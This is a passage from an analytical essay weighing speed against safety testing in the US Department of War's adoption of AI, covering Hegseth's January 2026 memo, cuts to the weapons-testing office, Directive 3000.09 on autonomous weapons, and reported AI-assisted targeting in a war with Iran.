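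Hegseth's memo also addressed part of the complaint about access. Project leaders report to the deputy secretary as well as to Michael, and the barrier board can escalate problems. In his January speech, Hegseth abolished three innovation councils that he said met without deciding anything. The rollout of GenAI.mil makes it hard to argue that the reorganization halted adoption. But it doesn't show that the old structure would have been slower, especially since the new one came with strong pressure from Hegseth.

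### Fast adoption and fast decisions

Most of the work on GenAI.mil has little to do with combat. Vincent reported that ChatGPT's military version would support planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. Its spread is good evidence that the department can quickly give many people a commercial tool, but weak evidence that AI helps commanders make better decisions in a crisis.

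The 2018 AI summary comes closest to separating the goal of keeping up with technology from the goal of deciding quickly in the field. Officials wanted rapid adoption, but they described AI as helping commanders mainly by finding options that reduce the danger to troops and civilians, though they also hoped for faster operations. The Cloud Strategy uses the same slogan for both goals.

The 2023 strategy, subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage", combines the goals most openly. Officials argued that new technology lets leaders make "better decisions faster" and that the department should therefore adopt it faster. This follows only if the tools are already good enough to improve decisions, because adopting them before then leads to worse decisions sooner.

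Hegseth's memo applies the same measures to both kinds of speed. Open Arsenal is meant to shorten the time it takes to make a weapon, and Agent Network the time it takes to use one. Hegseth ordered "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven projects without defining either.

Releasing a tool and learning from its mistakes also works much better for some uses than for others. Mechanics soon discover whether a part fails as AI predicted, and an office worker can read a draft before sending it. But a commander choosing among targeting options sees only those on the screen and may never learn that a better one was missing, and peacetime offers few chances to find out. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research center at the National Defense University, has argued that AI systems now help determine which data count and how options reach commanders, so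 superiority in decision-making depends more on controlling this process than on having faster weapons.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* gives the project's purpose as shortening the time it takes to turn intelligence into informed options. A commander who gets options in seconds could use the time saved to think, as Dunford wanted, or could act sooner. If officials measure cycle time from the arrival of intelligence to the decision, only acting sooner will count as an improvement.

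## The argument over speed and safety

Almost everyone in the debate wants military AI to be both timely and safe. They disagree about what to do when a test that might catch a fault would also delay delivery. Hegseth and his supporters consider delay the greater danger. Others reply that safety work speeds up adoption, or that haste causes accidents and pushes rivals to cut their own tests.

### Delay as the greater danger

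Hegseth made the case for speed most bluntly in his January 2026 AI memo for the Department of War, where he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He reasoned that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that troops cannot rely on models that are months or years old.

Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend, and in that sense he was accepting AI that sometimes does things people don't intend. Officials also use it for agreement between offices, and elsewhere in the memo Hegseth wants existing policies to align with his orders. The technical sense seems more likely in a memo about AI.

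The argument for speed is most convincing when an enemy is already attacking with something new. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the national counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A base with no defense against small drones is exposed every day it waits, so a mediocre defense may well be better than none. Supporters of speed can also argue that if tired analysts already misidentify targets, an imperfect AI tool is worth adopting as long as it makes fewer mistakes.

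But Hegseth's sentence is close to true by definition, because moving "not fast enough" is bad whatever the right speed is. He did not say how to find that speed. An official deciding whether to test a system for another month needs to know what harm the delay could do and what harm the testing might prevent. The answer will be different for a travel-form assistant than for a targeting system.

### Safety as a condition of speed

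The Defense Innovation Board, which wanted the department to release software every few weeks, also wrote the department's ethical principles for AI. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019 after a 15-month study, lists five: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five, with some changes of wording, in February 2020.

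Reliability and governability have the most to do with testing. The board defines a reliable system as one with a well-defined area of use, within which the department tests its safety, security and robustness throughout its life. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The board thought these principles were compatible with speed. It wanted AI testing to follow the guidelines in its software study. It also quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who feared facing an enemy with "a fully AI-enabled force" and having only seconds or microseconds to decide.

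To reconcile the two aims, the board proposed sorting the department's uses of AI by risk. Officials would encourage "rapid adoption of mature technologies in low-risk applications" and apply more scrutiny where the technology was immature or failure could do more harm. Tying caution to the consequences of failure supplies part of the test missing from Mattis's strategy.

The Defense Innovation Board argued in the supporting document for its *AI Principles* that people inside the department had to trust AI before they could adopt it effectively. It called any advantage gained at the expense of American values "self-defeating". The department's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway took up the point about trust and presented responsible AI as an enabler rather than "a set of barriers". Troops will not use a system they do not trust, so fielding it early would bring no benefit.

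That is plausible for weapons, since a crew that doubts its equipment will often switch it off. It is less convincing for office tools, since GenAI.mil has spread even though nobody has proved it reliable for every task. People can also trust a system more than its reliability warrants, and an unsafe system then spreads quickly.

The board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships as its example of safe engineering. They had traveled more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident that damaged human health or marine life. This record is good evidence that the department can operate dangerous machines safely, but not that safety saves time, because the naval reactor program is famous for being strict rather than fast.

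Hegseth's memo has since changed what the department emphasizes in "responsible AI". In a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The passage omits reliability and the ability to shut a system down. He did not repeal the five principles by name, but he told the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo.

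### Accidents and races

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that technological superiority is not the same as security. A military that stays ahead by adopting complex, opaque and novel technology should expect accidents, sabotage and unforeseen interactions, and will sometimes lose control of what it has built. Danzig doubted that keeping a human in the loop would help much, because that person relies on information from the machine and may have little time to question it.

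Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has described how competition could make this worse. Neither side can see how thoroughly the other tests its systems. Each suspects the other of cutting corners and reduces its own testing to keep up. If both then field their weapons six months sooner, neither gains a lead, and the weapons are more likely to fail. Scharre has also argued that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race in the traditional sense. He worries more about the pressure to cut testing, which can arise even when budgets are small.

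Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the 2023 revision of that policy, has warned about the speed of both combat and procurement. A country that expects to lose a war fought at machine speed may hand more decisions to machines or attack first.

One of Scharre's main examples is the Patriot air-defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been in service since the 1980s, but its crews had seconds to decide and had learned to trust its software. The case therefore supports the warning about fast decisions better than the warning about fast fielding. It also shows that a system can still have faults after long service.

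In a June letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, argued that an opponent might deliberately trick "hastily fielded systems" into hitting American troops, allies or civilians, a danger that a simple count of accidents would not capture. The country where it happened might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego cited no case of this happening, and he asked whether the department had assessed the possibility.

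The main reply to these warnings is that militaries have their own reasons to avoid unreliable weapons. Horowitz himself told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the systems it deploys. Commanders do not want equipment that kills their own troops or fails in battle. That gives them a strong incentive to prevent frequent faults that affect their own forces, but a weaker one to prevent rare faults, harm to distant civilians, and mistakes that nobody traces back to the software.

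### What the slogan leaves out

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. All its numbers are invented, and its units could stand for lives, money or anything else that people agree to count. Suppose that each month of delay costs 10 units. The chance of a serious failure starts at 20 percent, and every three months of testing halves it. If a failure would cost F units, the total expected cost of testing for t months is:

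10t + F × 0.20 × 2^(−t/3)

Each month of delay adds 10 units of harm. The first three months of testing cut the risk of failure by ten percentage points and the next three by only five, so the expected harm from failure falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Testing is worthwhile until another month would reduce that expected harm by less than 10 units.

| Cost of a serious failure | Expected cost if fielded at once | Best length of testing | Expected cost at that point | Remaining chance of failure |
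|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | None | 20 | 20% |
| 500 | 100 | About 3.6 months | About 80 | About 9% |
| 2,000 | 400 | About 9.6 months | About 140 | About 2% |

The harm from delay is the same in every row, yet the best length of testing ranges from zero to almost ten months. "Relevance" covers only the harm from delay. To choose a date, an official also needs to know how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do.

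Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if at war amounts to treating delay as more harmful. If a month of delay does 30 units of harm instead of 10, the department should field the 500-unit system at once but still test the 2,000-unit system for almost five months.

Better testing saves time and reduces risk. If testers could halve the chance of failure every month instead of every three months, the best testing period for the 500-unit system would fall from 3.6 months to 2.8, and the total expected loss would fall from about 80 to about 42. This supports the claim that safety enables speed better than the argument about trust does, but it requires spending on testers, ranges and automated tests, not on more paperwork.

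The model does not include rivals' reactions, so it leaves out the race that Scharre described. It also leaves out what is learned from use, although troops often find faults that testers miss, which favors fielding an early version on a small scale. The harm from delay is constant in the model, whereas lacking a weapon may do little harm in peacetime and a great deal on the first day of a war. The model also uses a known chance of failure, but in practice nobody knows it in advance, and testing is one of the main ways to find out.

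### Cuts to the testing office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee realistic testing of major weapons and report on it to lawmakers. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, operational tests are meant to show whether a weapon is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications.

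In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff by about half. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, 94 people in all. He allowed it 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. That makes 46, but Breaking Defense (2025) describes the senior executive as one of the 30 civilians, which would make it 45. The order cut the civilian staff by more than 60 percent and added three military positions.

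The office lost a larger share of its budget than of its staff. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. An August 2026 letter about a GAO review of the office, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cites a USNI News report of an 80 percent budget cut. The figures are consistent if the office had been spending about $375 million a year. Contractors may account for much of the difference between the staff and budget cuts, since Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire them. The Project On Government Oversight notes that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

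Hegseth justified the cuts partly by speed, saying an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. Some of those functions may have been redundant, and the cuts do not abolish testing. But the office still has the same legal duties. Unless it was badly overstaffed before, with half the people it must either examine each weapon less closely or take longer, and taking longer would defeat the purpose of the cuts.

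### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the department's main policy on weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Under the directive, such weapons must work as intended in realistic conditions, resist enemy interference and let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review certain weapons.

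The directive defines and regulates weapons that can attack without further human action, so its requirement is looser than a Pentagon official suggested in telling NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The deputy secretary can also waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported around the time of the 2023 revision. Before then, the Pentagon had said that no weapon had been required to go through the review, which could mean that none qualified or that those that did got waivers. The review is therefore poor evidence that the directive slows weapons down.

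President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to finish it and requires a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. There seems to have been no public report of a new version by early December, though the department may have finished one without announcing it.

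Trump's order calls for both speed and safety. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but people can disagree about which barriers are unnecessary, just as they can about which approvals are "cumbersome", the word Mattis used. The order also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that the system pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. Five months earlier, Hegseth had told officials to accept imperfect alignment. If he used the word in that sense, the order requires the same quality that he had said could be imperfect.

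The timetable is also a problem, because officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which made those methods due a month after the new weapons rules that ought to rely on them. But a slow revision would have drawbacks too. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be outdated within six months.

A larger gap concerns software that recommends targets but does not fire, such as Agent Network. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". In the Senate, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would make it policy to maximize autonomy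 while requiring review and verification. That is closer to the innovation board's position than to a ban.

The department's dispute with Anthropic was mostly about whether a supplier could forbid certain lawful uses, not how quickly the military should adopt AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the department's rejection of the company's limits as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That may prove right, but the department could refuse contract limits and still keep safety tests.

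### Reliability in the field

There is little public evidence of how well the military's AI works in combat. NOTUS wrote in June 2026 that Claude had reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams were presumably working at once. The figure shows that the military can use AI quickly and on a large scale, but not how many of the targets were correct.

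Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school labeled as a military facility. The reported cause was outdated data, not an AI error, and the same data could have misled a human planner. Testing the AI model alone would probably not have caught the mistake. Updating the target records faster might have prevented the strike, but planners who approve targets faster have less time to notice that a record is old.

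Hegseth's memo is unlikely to produce much better evidence. He ordered benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models but did not ask for a count of errors. A good measure of mission impact might include errors, but the department could also count a thousand strikes as a success without checking what they hit. The Senate's version of the 2027 defense bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Based on NOTUS's description of the incident requirement, mistakes by software that only recommends targets might still go unreported.
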